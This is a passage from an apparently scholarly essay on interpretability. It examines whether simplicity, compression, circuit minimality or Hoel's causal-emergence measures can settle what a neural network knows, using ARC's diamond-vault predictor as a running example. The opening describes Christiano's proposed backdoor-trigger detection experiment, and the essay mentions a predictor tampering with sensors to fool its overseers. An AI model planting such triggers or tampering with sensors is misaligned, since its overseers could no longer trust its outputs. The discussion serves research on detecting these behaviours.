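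Christiano proposes an experiment that tests mechanisms more directly. An attacker trains a network to do an ordinary task and also to give a large output whenever the input contains a secret trigger. A defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the trigger. Given inputs that produce large outputs, the method must then identify which of those outputs the trigger caused. Christiano also suggests testing distinctions that arise without an attacker. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may not know the fact, or it may think that the character doesn't. In experiments like these, researchers can know which mechanism produced each output. Christiano acknowledges that success would not prove that a method can detect real tampering with sensors. He would still consider it stronger evidence than most approaches can offer, because he sees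 no reason for such a method to stop working once a system becomes more capable than people.

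## Does preferring the simplest explanation leave only one?

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers usually prefer the simplest. Christiano and colleagues, for example, asked whether penalizing complexity would select the honest reporter. Under the schema from the first section, this rule would mean that a network knows F when the simplest adequate explanation of its predictions relies on F. The rule can settle disputes only if people agree on what "simplest" means and only one explanation is simplest in that sense.

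Interpretability researchers use "simple" in at least three ways. Some count components, so a circuit with 12 edges is simpler than one with 40. Some measure how many bits it takes to write the explanation down, so a complicated component adds more length than a plain one. Others add a penalty for the explanation's errors to its length and look for the lowest total.

These criteria can conflict badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which each input has its own component, which gives the network's output on that input and is switched off for all others. Each answer would then need only one component, and the outputs would match the network's exactly. But the components would form a lookup table, which with enough inputs would be longer than the network itself and would give no prediction for any input it didn't contain.

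### What a gate costs

Algorithm A for XOR, (x or y) and not (x and y), uses four gates (two ANDs, an OR and a NOT). Algorithm B, (x and not y) or (y and not x), uses five (two ANDs, an OR and two NOTs). If every gate counts equally, A is simpler, and someone who relied on simplicity would conclude that a network computing XOR computes whether both inputs are on.

In a neural network, though, a unit can use the opposite of an input by giving it a negative weight, so it may be fairer to make negated inputs free. We can then write A as

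(x or y) and (not x or not y)

where the second half still means "not both". A now costs 3, and so does B. The network is the same as before, but the preference for A has become a tie.

Engineers can also build any logic circuit from a single kind of gate, NAND, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. XOR then takes at least four gates:

g1 = x nand y

g2 = x nand g1

g3 = y nand g1

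output = g2 nand g3

Here g1 is "not both", the value that distinguishes A from B. But g2 is off exactly when x is on and y is off, and g3 is off exactly when y is on and x is off, so they are B's two values with on and off swapped. The shortest NAND explanation therefore contains the distinctive parts of both algorithms.

Preferring short formulas still rules out some rival explanations. Many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted were algorithm A with a redundant step, and any of these measures of length would rule them out.

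Kolmogorov complexity may seem to avoid having to choose a set of gates. For a string s and a computer U, K_U(s) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print s. U can also run programs written for another computer, V, if it first receives an interpreter that translates V's instructions. The interpreter has a fixed length, and the same holds in the other direction, so

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

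where the constant c depends on the two computers but not on s. If s takes a million bits to describe, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. Two explanations of a small network may differ by only a few bits, and then changing the computer can reverse their order. The order is certain to survive only if the gap is more than 2c. There is also no program that calculates Kolmogorov complexity correctly for every string.

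We must also decide which string to measure. The outputs of XOR are the string 0110 whether algorithm A or B produces them, so their complexity is the same for both. A program that prints the four digits may be shorter than one that computes them. To compare the algorithms, we have to measure written descriptions of them, and the result again depends on the language we choose.

### Paying for errors

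A short explanation may be short because it gets more wrong. The two-part code, from an area of statistics called minimum description length, charges for both:

total length = L(E) + L(D given E)

L(E) is the length of the explanation E in bits, and L(D given E) is the number of bits it takes to correct E's errors on the data D, here the network's outputs. Suppose a network answers yes or no. Explanation S takes 40 bits and is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, while explanation T takes 160 bits and is wrong on 0.2 percent. To correct e errors among n inputs, we can state how many there are and which inputs they fall on, which takes

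log2(n + 1) + log2 C(n, e)

bits, where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e inputs out of n.

| Inputs | Errors of S | Total for S | Errors of T | Total for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 59 bits | 0 | 167 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 | 188 bits | 2 | 189 bits |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,463 bits | 20 | 378 bits |

The simplest explanation is S with 100 inputs and T with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, they differ by one bit, so a slightly different way of writing them down could change which is simpler.

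Data is limited in many sciences, but researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like, so they partly choose n. The network's own weights also count as an explanation. They are very long but make no errors, so with enough inputs they beat any explanation with a fixed error rate. To get a shorter explanation, researchers have to decide how much extra length a reduction in error justifies.

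They can put off that decision by plotting accuracy against simplicity. An explanation is on the frontier if no other is better in one respect without being worse in the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend comparing explanations on such a curve. This eliminates those that are both longer and less accurate than another, but it usually leaves explanations at different levels of detail, from a few rough rules up to the whole network. These may fit together, with each shorter one merging details of a longer one, but nothing guarantees this. For example, a short explanation of the vault's predictor might mention only light, while a longer one mentions the diamond.

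Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a formula for what the physicist David Deutsch calls a hard-to-vary explanation, one that people can't easily adjust to fit any new finding. It is a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the two-part total with its sign reversed. A local maximum only has to beat the explanations that small edits would produce, so one network can have many hard-to-vary explanations.

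### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even where a single smallest explanation exists, finding it may be impractical. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal, using a toy network with inputs x1 and x2. Its six nodes compute

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 xor x2

v6 = 0

and the output combines all six with XOR. The repeated values cancel, so the network outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful if XOR applied to its nodes also always gives x2.

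| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is a node whose removal breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v1 |

The circuit of v2 and v4 computes x2 indirectly, through x1. Someone who found this circuit would say that the network's answer relies on x1, while someone who found v1 alone would say that it doesn't. Five circuits are subset-minimal, namely v1 and the four pairs that join v2 or v3 with v4 or v5, so we have to count nodes to single out v1. If we added two more copies of v1 that cancelled each other, three one-node circuits would tie, although all three would compute the same thing.

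Circuits that meet stricter definitions of minimality take more tests to find. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. Repeatedly trying to remove each remaining component finds a locally minimal one in at most about n² tests. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,500 edges, the first method takes about 15 tests and the second up to about a billion, and each test may be slow.

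If adding components to a faithful circuit never broke it, every locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal. But in the toy network, adding v2 to v1 breaks the circuit. The same may happen in language models, where some heads seem to interfere with a task.

Finding the circuit with the fewest components is harder still. Hadad and colleagues connect it to the minimum hitting set problem. In a network where adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group whose removal breaks the behavior, and the smallest circuit is the smallest set that does. The minimum hitting set problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

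An explanation could also be a smaller equivalent network instead of a part of the original. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a common type of small network, finding the fewest hidden neurons needed to compute the same function is NP-hard, even when the input is a single number. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a stronger result for models of biological circuits. Finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behavior with all others switched off is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists think puts it beyond NP. This result is less relevant to language models because its proof relies on even simulating the circuits being that hard, whereas one pass through a language model is quick to compute.

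These results concern the worst case, and typical networks may be easier. They also don't show that a network has more than one smallest explanation. But they do mean that someone who reports a small circuit usually can't know whether it is the smallest, and which circuit they find will depend partly on the shortcuts in their search.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, another post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano is more hopeful because he doesn't ask for the smallest explanation, or even for one that a person could follow. He conjectures that finding some adequate explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. His optimism doesn't depend on explanations always being smaller than models, and he gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on or off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits, while explaining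 why certain cells tend to be on together may require describing a pattern of 250 cells.

Still, he expects a search to find such a pattern about as quickly as the simulation produces it, though he says he has neither a strong argument for the conjecture nor a compelling counterexample. The Game of Life is also a problem for anyone who prefers short descriptions, because the shortest program that reproduces the grid contains only the rules and leaves out the pattern that explains the regularity. A minimal description of the vault's predictor might leave out the diamond in the same way.

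### Compression as the criterion

Several groups have developed methods that judge explanations by their length. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a code for sending a network's activations. The sender transmits the dictionary and then, for each activation, which latents are active and how strongly. They argue that seeking sparsity is a special case of seeking the shortest message, and that the sparsest code sometimes doesn't give the shortest message.

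In the earlier example of three colors and three shapes, suppose that every object has one color and one shape, each at full strength. With nine combined latents, such as "blue square", naming the active one takes log2 9 = 3.17 bits. With six separate latents, naming one of three colors and one of three shapes also takes 3.17 bits. Sparsity favors the nine, while description length favors the six because their dictionary is shorter. But the result depends on the code. If the sender names any two latents out of six, without using the fact that one is a color and the other a shape, each object takes log2 15 = 3.91 bits. With enough objects, the extra bits outweigh the savings from the shorter dictionary, and description length also favors the nine.

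*Interpretability as Compression* ran its test on images of handwritten digits, which provide little evidence about language models. Ayonrinde, who co-wrote that paper, and Jaburi later credited the new criterion with preventing unwanted feature splitting, giving a principled choice of dictionary size and making the explanation unique. They also say that how to ensure the latents matter to the rest of the network's computation is still an open question.

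Bushnaq and colleagues break down the weights instead of the activations. Earlier versions mostly handled toy models. The 2026 version, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. Training favors pieces such that only a few matter on any input and removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. An adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most. This excludes the lookup table, because its unused pieces would corrupt the output if left on.

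Counting the pieces used on each input was not enough, because a single piece could do two unrelated jobs on different inputs, and splitting it would not lower the count on any input. The researchers therefore added an extra penalty on pieces that the model needs often. They argue that a piece needed on more inputs causes more total error when it is slightly wrong, so describing it accurately enough takes more bits.

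Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD kept about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. When the training was repeated with half to four times as many pieces available, the model used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, counted slightly differently. Transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, used almost as many latents as they were given. In this respect VPD avoids feature splitting.

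However, the pieces themselves changed with the random seed. When the researchers compared each piece with its closest match in another run, the average similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for those read, up from about 0.13 before training. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one. They note that networks may learn well because many solutions work.

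The decomposition is also only roughly accurate. With just the pieces that mattered, the model did about as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A stronger adversary could still find supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecked the output.

To group pieces into larger mechanisms, the researchers minimize

cost = sum over groups of s × (log2 k + α × r)

where s is how often the model needs the group, k is the number of groups and r is the number of pieces in the group. Naming a group takes log2 k bits, and α sets the price of describing its contents. Take two single pieces that the model needs equally often, and suppose that whenever it needs one, it needs the other half the time. With 10,000 groups, merging them lowers the cost if α is below about 6.6. They are therefore one mechanism if α is 5 and two if it is 10. The researchers did not tune α carefully. They describe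 it as a matter of how much one cares about short accounts of single inputs compared with an account of the whole dataset.

They also ask what kind of description should be short. VPD shortens the list of weights used on each input, but the goal is a short account of the computation, and they know of no principled, general way to measure how short such an account is. They suggest that future versions have an adjustable cut-off, so that one decomposition could give anything from a rough summary to a complete account.

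Compact proofs, like those by Wu and colleagues for networks that combine permutations, measure an explanation's simplicity by how quickly a program can use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest guarantee but takes the longest, so there is again a frontier, here between tightness and speed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this approach promising because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, though Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs. Researchers don't yet know how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Two explanations could also give the same guarantee in the same time.

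### Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

Simplicity can decide what a network knows only if it is a sign of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it is. They count it among the three most important explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, along with being hard to vary and succeeding on new data. They discuss counting entities, description length and Kolmogorov complexity as measures of simplicity. They acknowledge that different measures may rank explanations differently, and leave open which one suits interpretability.

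Probability theory seems to support them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation E given the data D is proportional to P(E) × P(D given E). Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

−log2 P(E given D) = −log2 P(E) − log2 P(D given E) + a constant

If the prior probability P(E) is 2 to the power of −L(E), the right-hand side is the two-part total plus a constant, so the shortest code belongs to the most probable explanation. But choosing this prior assumes that shorter explanations are more probable. Some preference for shorter explanations is unavoidable, because infinitely many possible explanations have to share a total probability of 1, so very long ones must on the whole be improbable. This doesn't imply that an explanation with four gates is more probable than one with five.

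Sutter and colleagues trained two networks with known algorithms for the same function. One uses "(a and b) or (b and c)", which takes three gates, and the other uses "b and (a or c)", which takes two. A researcher who looked only at outputs and chose the shorter formula would be wrong about the first network, although swaps under linear alignment maps distinguished the two. If the two-part code also counts errors on those swaps, the three-gate formula can have the shorter total code for the network that uses it. Simplicity then decides only between explanations that fit the experiments equally well.

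There is also little reason to expect a trained network to work in the simplest possible way. Pushing small networks to use fewer connections did little to make their explanations unique. GPT-2 has backup heads, and the three-edge circuit for indirect objects is short partly because it leaves out other ways the network can reach the answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer short descriptions for a more modest reason, that people understand them more easily and can combine them into a larger picture. They would leave out circuits that are barely active. They concede that this makes the description only mostly faithful, but they usually find the shorter description worth it. If simplicity is only a convenience, the vault's owner can use it to choose which account of the predictor to read first. Even if the account that mentions only light is a few bits shorter than the one that mentions the diamond,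 and both survive every intervention, the owner has no reason to conclude that the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is.

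## Does preferring the most causal level of description leave only one?

Explanations can be ranked by how well they identify causes, as well as by how short they are. This assumes that every system has a level of description at which its causes are clearest. If we could find that level in a neural network, we could set aside rival explanations that are too detailed or too coarse. Philosophers have developed this idea, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has built a numerical measure from a version of it.

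### Red or scarlet?

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did not. On his view a cause should be proportional to its effect, with as much detail as the effect requires and no more. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "colored" is too general, because she would have ignored a green one.

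The philosopher James Woodward holds that, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Replacing the scarlet target with a green one would have prevented the peck, so scarlet seems to pass this test too. In a blog post, *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward objects that "scarlet" is overly specific because it doesn't convey that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. In a reply to a commentator, *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he explains that a proportional claim represents the full range of dependencies relevant to a specified effect.

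That range depends on which alternatives we consider. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's account puts too few limits on the variables an explanation may use. Suppose the variable for the target's color has only two values, scarlet and green. Then "scarlet" explains Sophie's pecking as well as "red" does, because the variable includes no other shade of red. Or suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her or offers her food. A variable with the values "red target, tickling or food" and "none of these" covers more of what makes her peck than color does, but it is a poor explanation. Franklin-Hall concludes that the account either fails to prefer high-level explanations or favors ones so general that they are almost uninformative.

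Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Woodward's approach does favor moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality. Franklin-Hall proposes a different standard in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* (2019), where the best explanation cites the causes that do most to make the event stable, with the least detail. As with accuracy and length in the previous section, this standard can select a single best explanation only if we first decide how much added detail a given gain in stability justifies.

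### Effective information

Hoel's approach starts from a system that moves between a fixed number of states, with known probabilities for each move. To compute its effective information, we set the system to each of its n states equally often and measure how much the chosen state tells us about the next one:

EI = (1/n) × (sum of D(s) over all states s)

D(s) = sum over next states t of P(t given s) × log2 [P(t given s) / P(t)]

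P(t) is the average probability of t over all the starting states, so D(s) is large when starting from s makes the probabilities of the next states very different from their averages.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those three states at random, each with probability 1/3. State 4 always leads back to itself. If we start in each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four. For states 1 to 3, D is log2 of (1/3)/(1/4), or 0.415, and for state 4 it is log2 of 1/(1/4), or 2. The average is

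(3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits

We can now group states 1 to 3 into a single state, G. The system always stays in whichever state it starts in, G or 4, so we can predict the next state exactly. With the two starting states used equally often, D is log2 of 1/(1/2), or 1, for both, so the effective information is 1 bit.

Grouping raised the score, an effect Hoel calls causal emergence. He compares the system to a noisy communication line that scrambles the symbols 1, 2 and 3 among themselves. A sender who treats all four symbols as separate can send 2 bits at a time, but with many errors, while one who uses only G and 4 sends 1 bit at a time without errors. If we accept the measure, the grouped description is the most causal level of this system because it has the highest score.

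### Where the gain comes from

The two scores come from different experiments. Under the detailed description, the system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time. Under the grouped description, it starts there half the time, because state 4 is one of that description's two states. It starts in states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each. If we use the same starting frequencies for both descriptions, the gain disappears.

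| Starting frequencies | Detailed description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each of the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 each for states 1 to 3, 1/2 for state 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In general, with matching frequencies, the detailed description can never score lower than the grouped one, because the detailed state determines the group.

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Scott Aaronson called the whole effect "a normalization issue". In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee point out that giving the groups equal frequencies generally gives the detailed states unequal ones. They consider the equal frequencies an artificial addition and question their relevance to the system under study. On their reading, Hoel's score describes what a system could do if something drove it with the best frequencies,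 whether or not anything does.

Eberhardt and Lee also object that the measure can merge states with different effects. In one of Hoel's examples with eight states, the best description merges the first seven, although state 1 never leads to state 6 or 7 and state 4 leads to one of them three times in seven. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that may affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on the mixture of the two. Exact causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions to have matching effects, rules out such groups.

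Their second objection is that Hoel's method usually gives different descriptions depending on whether one groups the states and then follows the grouped system for two steps, or follows the detailed system for two steps and then groups the states. In a neural network, the best grouping could therefore depend on whether a researcher treats two successive layers as two steps or as one.

### Hoel's replies

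Hoel acknowledged in his 2016 paper that grouping "warps" the frequencies, and said this is how a description comes to use the system's full capacity. He also suggested that nature may intervene on a system with similar regularities, in answer to the worry that the experimenter imposes the frequencies. Aaronson objected that nature might equally supply many other frequencies. Hoel sent him a five-page response, and Aaronson then said he stood by his criticism.

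Comolatti and Hoel (2022) replied at greater length in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, testing a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology and statistics. They used three sets of frequencies for the system's states: equal frequencies, the frequencies the system settles into by itself, and equal frequencies for only the states close to the current one. They found that grouping could strengthen causes on all the measures, and generally under all three sets of frequencies.

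This shows that the result doesn't depend on one formula, but nearly all the measures score a cause higher for being sufficient, meaning that the effect reliably follows. An effect that groups several outcomes is always at least as probable as any one of them, so coarser descriptions start with an advantage on sufficiency. Many of the measures also depend on whether the effect could have happened without the cause, which stops the coarsest description from automatically scoring highest. None of this resolves Aaronson's point about bits, since the coarse description can't have an advantage when the two descriptions have matching frequencies.

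Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaced the measure. The new score is

determinism − degeneracy = EI / log2 n

where determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same one. Hoel still recommends equal frequencies at each level. Nobody judging whether a switch controls a lamp, he argues, would weight "on" and "off" by the number of atoms in each position. But he no longer needs them to detect a gain, and he gives an example in which grouping raises the score even though both descriptions use the frequencies the system produces by itself.

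In the four-state system, with a quarter of the starts in each state, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The detailed description has log2 4 = 2 bits available, so dividing gives it a score of 0.41. The grouped one has log2 2 = 1 bit available, so it scores 0.81. The grouped description scores higher because it uses a larger share of its available bits. That share may be a reasonable thing to care about, but a higher score doesn't mean that the grouped description contains causal information the detailed one lacks.

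The division also removes a distinction that Hoel had defended. His 2016 paper compares a switch that turns a lamp on and off with a dial that sets another lamp to any of 256 brightness levels. Both control their lamps perfectly, but effective information is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial, which he called a crucial causal difference. The new score is 1 for both. Hoel says that people who want a single level for modeling can put the number of states back in and weigh it against the gain. They would then have to decide how much the number of states counts.

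### Several levels, and ties between them

In his revision, Hoel also gives up the search for a single best level. He now thinks that many systems work at several levels at once, as a computer does at the levels of circuits, machine code and operating system. He follows one path from the detailed description to coarser ones and credits each level with whatever it adds to the score. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible grouping. A grouping counts if it scores higher than every finer description it could come from.

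The four-state system has 15 possible groupings, and five of them count by this rule. The detailed description scores 0.41. Merging any two of states 1 to 3 raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. The three groupings that score 0.58 each merge a different pair, although states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically. Jansma and Hoel build some systems in which only one grouped level adds anything, but they present these as special designs and expect real systems to be more complex.

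Choosing the level with the highest score also may not leave a single winner, because levels can tie. Eberhardt and Lee suspected that two groupings of different sizes could tie for the most effective information even if neither was a coarser version of the other. Groupings of the same size certainly can. For instance, the example could have a fifth state, with the system moving at random among states 1 to 3 or at random between states 4 and 5. Merging 1 with 2, 1 with 3 or 2 with 3, and leaving everything else separate, gives 1 bit each time. Using just two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, also gives 1 bit, and no description of this system can score higher.

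The 2025 score breaks that tie in favor of the two groups, but it produces other ties. Suppose a system has three states, where 1 and 2 each lead only to themselves and 3 leads to either of them with equal probability. The detailed description scores 0.42, and merging 3 with either 1 or 2 scores 0.55. Hoel breaks ties by choosing the description with more states, but both of these have two. His 2025 paper would exclude both, since it accepts only groupings that reproduce the detailed system's behavior exactly. Jansma and Hoel dropped that requirement, saying that it made no significant difference to their results, so under their version both groupings would count.

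### What about trained networks?

Researchers have applied effective information to neural networks, but mostly for purposes other than choosing the best description of a network. Mattsson (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, fed random values into each layer, measured how much the layer's output revealed about them, and tracked how the connections changed during training. These measurements compare layers and stages of training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, used neural networks to find high-scoring descriptions of other systems. They found, for example, a single variable that summarizes brain scans of people watching film clips. In 2025 Hoel still listed the analysis of deep networks at several levels as a possible contribution of his theory.

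One obstacle is that the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the size of the system. A system with eight states has 4,140, and Jansma and Hoel needed a shortcut for their largest systems, which had 40 states. Ten on-or-off units have 1,024 states, and real activations can take more than two values. The review *Emergence (2025)* notes that Hoel's method requires people to choose a grouping strategy in advance. In a large network, that choice would determine which descriptions are scored.

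A second obstacle is that networks have no noise for grouping to remove. Once a layer's activations are fixed, so are the next layer's. Grouping can still help if many states lead to the same successor. In Hoel's 2016 paper, it raises the effective information of six deterministic logic gates from 2.43 bits to 3. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct in every layer. If we apply effective information to the activations those inputs produce, each one has its own successor in the next layer, so the detailed description already gets the highest possible score. The most causal level would then be the complete list of activations, which an explanation was supposed to improve on.

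### The answer depends on the behavior

Hoel's measure groups causes and effects in the same way, so it doesn't require choosing an effect to explain, but proportionality is always relative to an effect. A second pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet. Sophie and Alice may see the same target and peck in the same way, but the proportional cause is red for Sophie and scarlet for Alice. Eberhardt and Lee suggest grouping causes separately from effects. A goalkeeper who wants to know only whether a penalty will go left or right needs a much rougher description of the kick than someone predicting exactly where the ball will land.

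Once we fix the effect and the states that can cause it, there is one best grouping. It puts two states together exactly when they have the same effect, and any coarser grouping would combine states with different effects. In the XOR network with three hidden units, the four inputs produce four hidden states. The states for "only x" and "only y" turn the output on, and the states for "neither" and "both" turn it off, so the proportional description has two groups. If the network also had an output for "x and y", the proportional description would need three groups, because "neither" and "both" would no longer have the same effects.

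The two-group description is unique, but it only specifies that the output is on when the hidden units are in a state that turns it on. It leaves out the steps in which algorithms A and B differ, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Franklin-Hall warned about a similar emptiness. To include the steps, we have to name intermediate variables and treat them as further effects to explain, and we can choose those variables in several ways.

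Uniqueness also requires that grouped states have exactly the same effects. Eberhardt and Lee allow that this may be too strict, and would accept groups of states with very similar effects. But two states can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. In the three-state system above, state 3 is as close to state 1 as it is to state 2, while states 1 and 2 have nothing in common. A similarity cut-off loose enough to group state 3 with either of them gives no reason to choose between them.

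The first-letter experiment on Gemma has the same structure as the pigeon case. If the behavior is naming the first letter of "short", then "starts with S" is proportional and "is the word short" is too specific. If the behavior is spelling the whole word, "is the word short" fits better. Likewise, a real diamond and a perfect fake fall into one group for the vault's predictor unless the behavior includes the hammer blow.

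## Does what a network knows depend on how finely it is described?

Grouping a network's states affects which causes and which facts an explanation can mention. Suppose a small network controls the heater in a greenhouse, and its only internal state is a temperature reading from 1 to 8. We could describe the network by its exact reading, or only by whether the reading is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8). Either way, we divide the possible states into cells and treat all the states in a cell as the same. A proposition is expressible in a description when it is a union of cells, so that knowing which cell the state is in always tells us whether the proposition is true.

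| Description | Cells | "The reading is 4 or less" | "The reading is even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | each reading separately | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Paired | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1–2 and 3–4 | not expressible |
| Coarse | low, high | low | not expressible |

A set of n cells has 2^n unions, because each cell is either included or left out. The fine description can express 256 propositions, the paired one 16 and the coarse one four. Two of those four are trivial, since one is always true and the other is always false.

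### Finer descriptions express more

One description refines another if each cell of the coarser one is a union of cells of the finer one. Any proposition that is a union of coarse cells is then also a union of fine cells, so refining a description can add expressible propositions but never remove any. (Low/high and odd/even are both coarser than the eight readings, but neither refines the other.)

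The same reasoning applies to facts about the world. A network's state determines whether a fact holds if the fact is true in every situation that would put the network in that state, or in none of them. If knowing a fact only means that the fact can be expressed in terms of the description, then a finer description always attributes at least as much knowledge to the network as a coarser one.

At the finest level of description, a network would count as knowing everything its state determines, which is far too much. If a transformer's activations differ for every input, as they almost surely do with random weights, they determine every fact that follows from the text it has read. Christiano and colleagues give encrypted messages as an example of something a predictor could not feasibly decode. With common public-key encryption methods, the encrypted message and the public key together determine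 the original message, so a network that has read both would count as knowing the original even if no computer could feasibly recover it.

The coarsest description that still accounts for the network's behavior has one cell for each output. On that description, the greenhouse network knows only whether the heater should be on, and the vault's predictor knows only what the video will look like.

### What if the explanation must use the fact?

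The schema from the first section requires the explanation to rely on a fact, not just be able to express it. Suppose the heater is on when the reading is low. The fine description can express "the reading is even", but we can merge each odd reading with the even one above it and still predict the heater perfectly, so the explanation doesn't need to distinguish odd from even. It does need "low", because any grouping that can't express "low" puts a low reading and a high one in the same cell and will be wrong about the heater for one of them.

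A finer description no longer adds knowledge if we count only the facts that every adequate description must express. These facts are exactly the unions of cells in the coarsest adequate description, which is the proportional grouping from the previous section. If the network also switches on a lamp when the reading is even, that grouping needs four cells, and the network then knows whether the reading is even.

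Under this standard, the network may still know very little, since for a single output it counts as knowing only that output. The vault's owner can get more from the standard by asking the predictor for more forecasts, such as the result of the hammer blow.

"Relying on a fact" could also mean having a variable for it. The two-cell explanation of the heater has a variable for "low", but the explanation with eight rules, one for each reading, does not. On this interpretation, describing a system more finely can reduce what it counts as knowing, and a very detailed predictor might not count as knowing anything a person would ask about.

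### A model with no variable for the thing

Suppose the vault's predictor simulates atoms. It has variables for the position of each atom but none for the diamond. We can still express "the diamond is on the pedestal" as an enormous set of arrangements of atoms.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses a simpler case in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In ARC's hypothetical, scientists can't see the grid, but they have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. B fires 100 steps after A on 0.01 percent of steps, compared with the 0.0001 percent expected if the sensors were independent. The scientists train a model to predict the sensors, and the model happens to work by filling a large grid at random and applying the rules of the game to every cell. It has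 no variable for gliders.

An explanation that treats the cells as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. The scientists can improve it by adding that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004 percent at each position. If nothing gets in the way, the glider passes A and, 100 steps later, B. The improved explanation predicts the pattern on about 0.004 percent of steps, which is still too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors. It therefore relies on gliders, even though the model has no variable for them. A predictor that simulates atoms could know about the diamond in the same sense.

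The concept that comes out of the explanation may not match what people mean by "glider", though. Some patterns, called glider guns, produce one glider after another. Most people would call the gliders from a gun gliders too, but the explanation above includes the way gliders form by chance at the start, so a glider from a gun would count as abnormal. ARC suggests defining the glider as the latest common cause of both sensors firing, but is not sure this will work.

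### Matching the network's concepts to ours

To find out from the predictor whether the diamond is there, we have to know which union of its cells means "the diamond is there". Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things a person or a model uses to describe the world. Strictly, they use "ontology identification" for a simplified case, where the predictor uses a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence.

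Labels from easy cases are not enough to find the right union of cells. If the predictor's states fall into 20 cells and people can label 15 of them with certainty, then 2^5 = 32 unions agree with every label. The direct translator's answer may match one of these unions and the human simulator's another.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways in which the two ontologies could differ:

- The predictor's could be finer, as when people think about solid objects and fluids and the predictor thinks about atoms. They find this a useful picture but don't think it is very likely.
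- It could be coarser. A predictor might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. In that case, the cells may be too large to express the facts people ask about.
- It could be neither. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are not recognizably higher-level or lower-level versions of ours.

Some older evidence from language models suggests a partial mismatch with human categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a classifier to sort the internal representations of BERT and ELMo, two early language models, into subclasses that nobody had named. Some subclasses matched these categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others reflected different distinctions, for example between large and small numbers.

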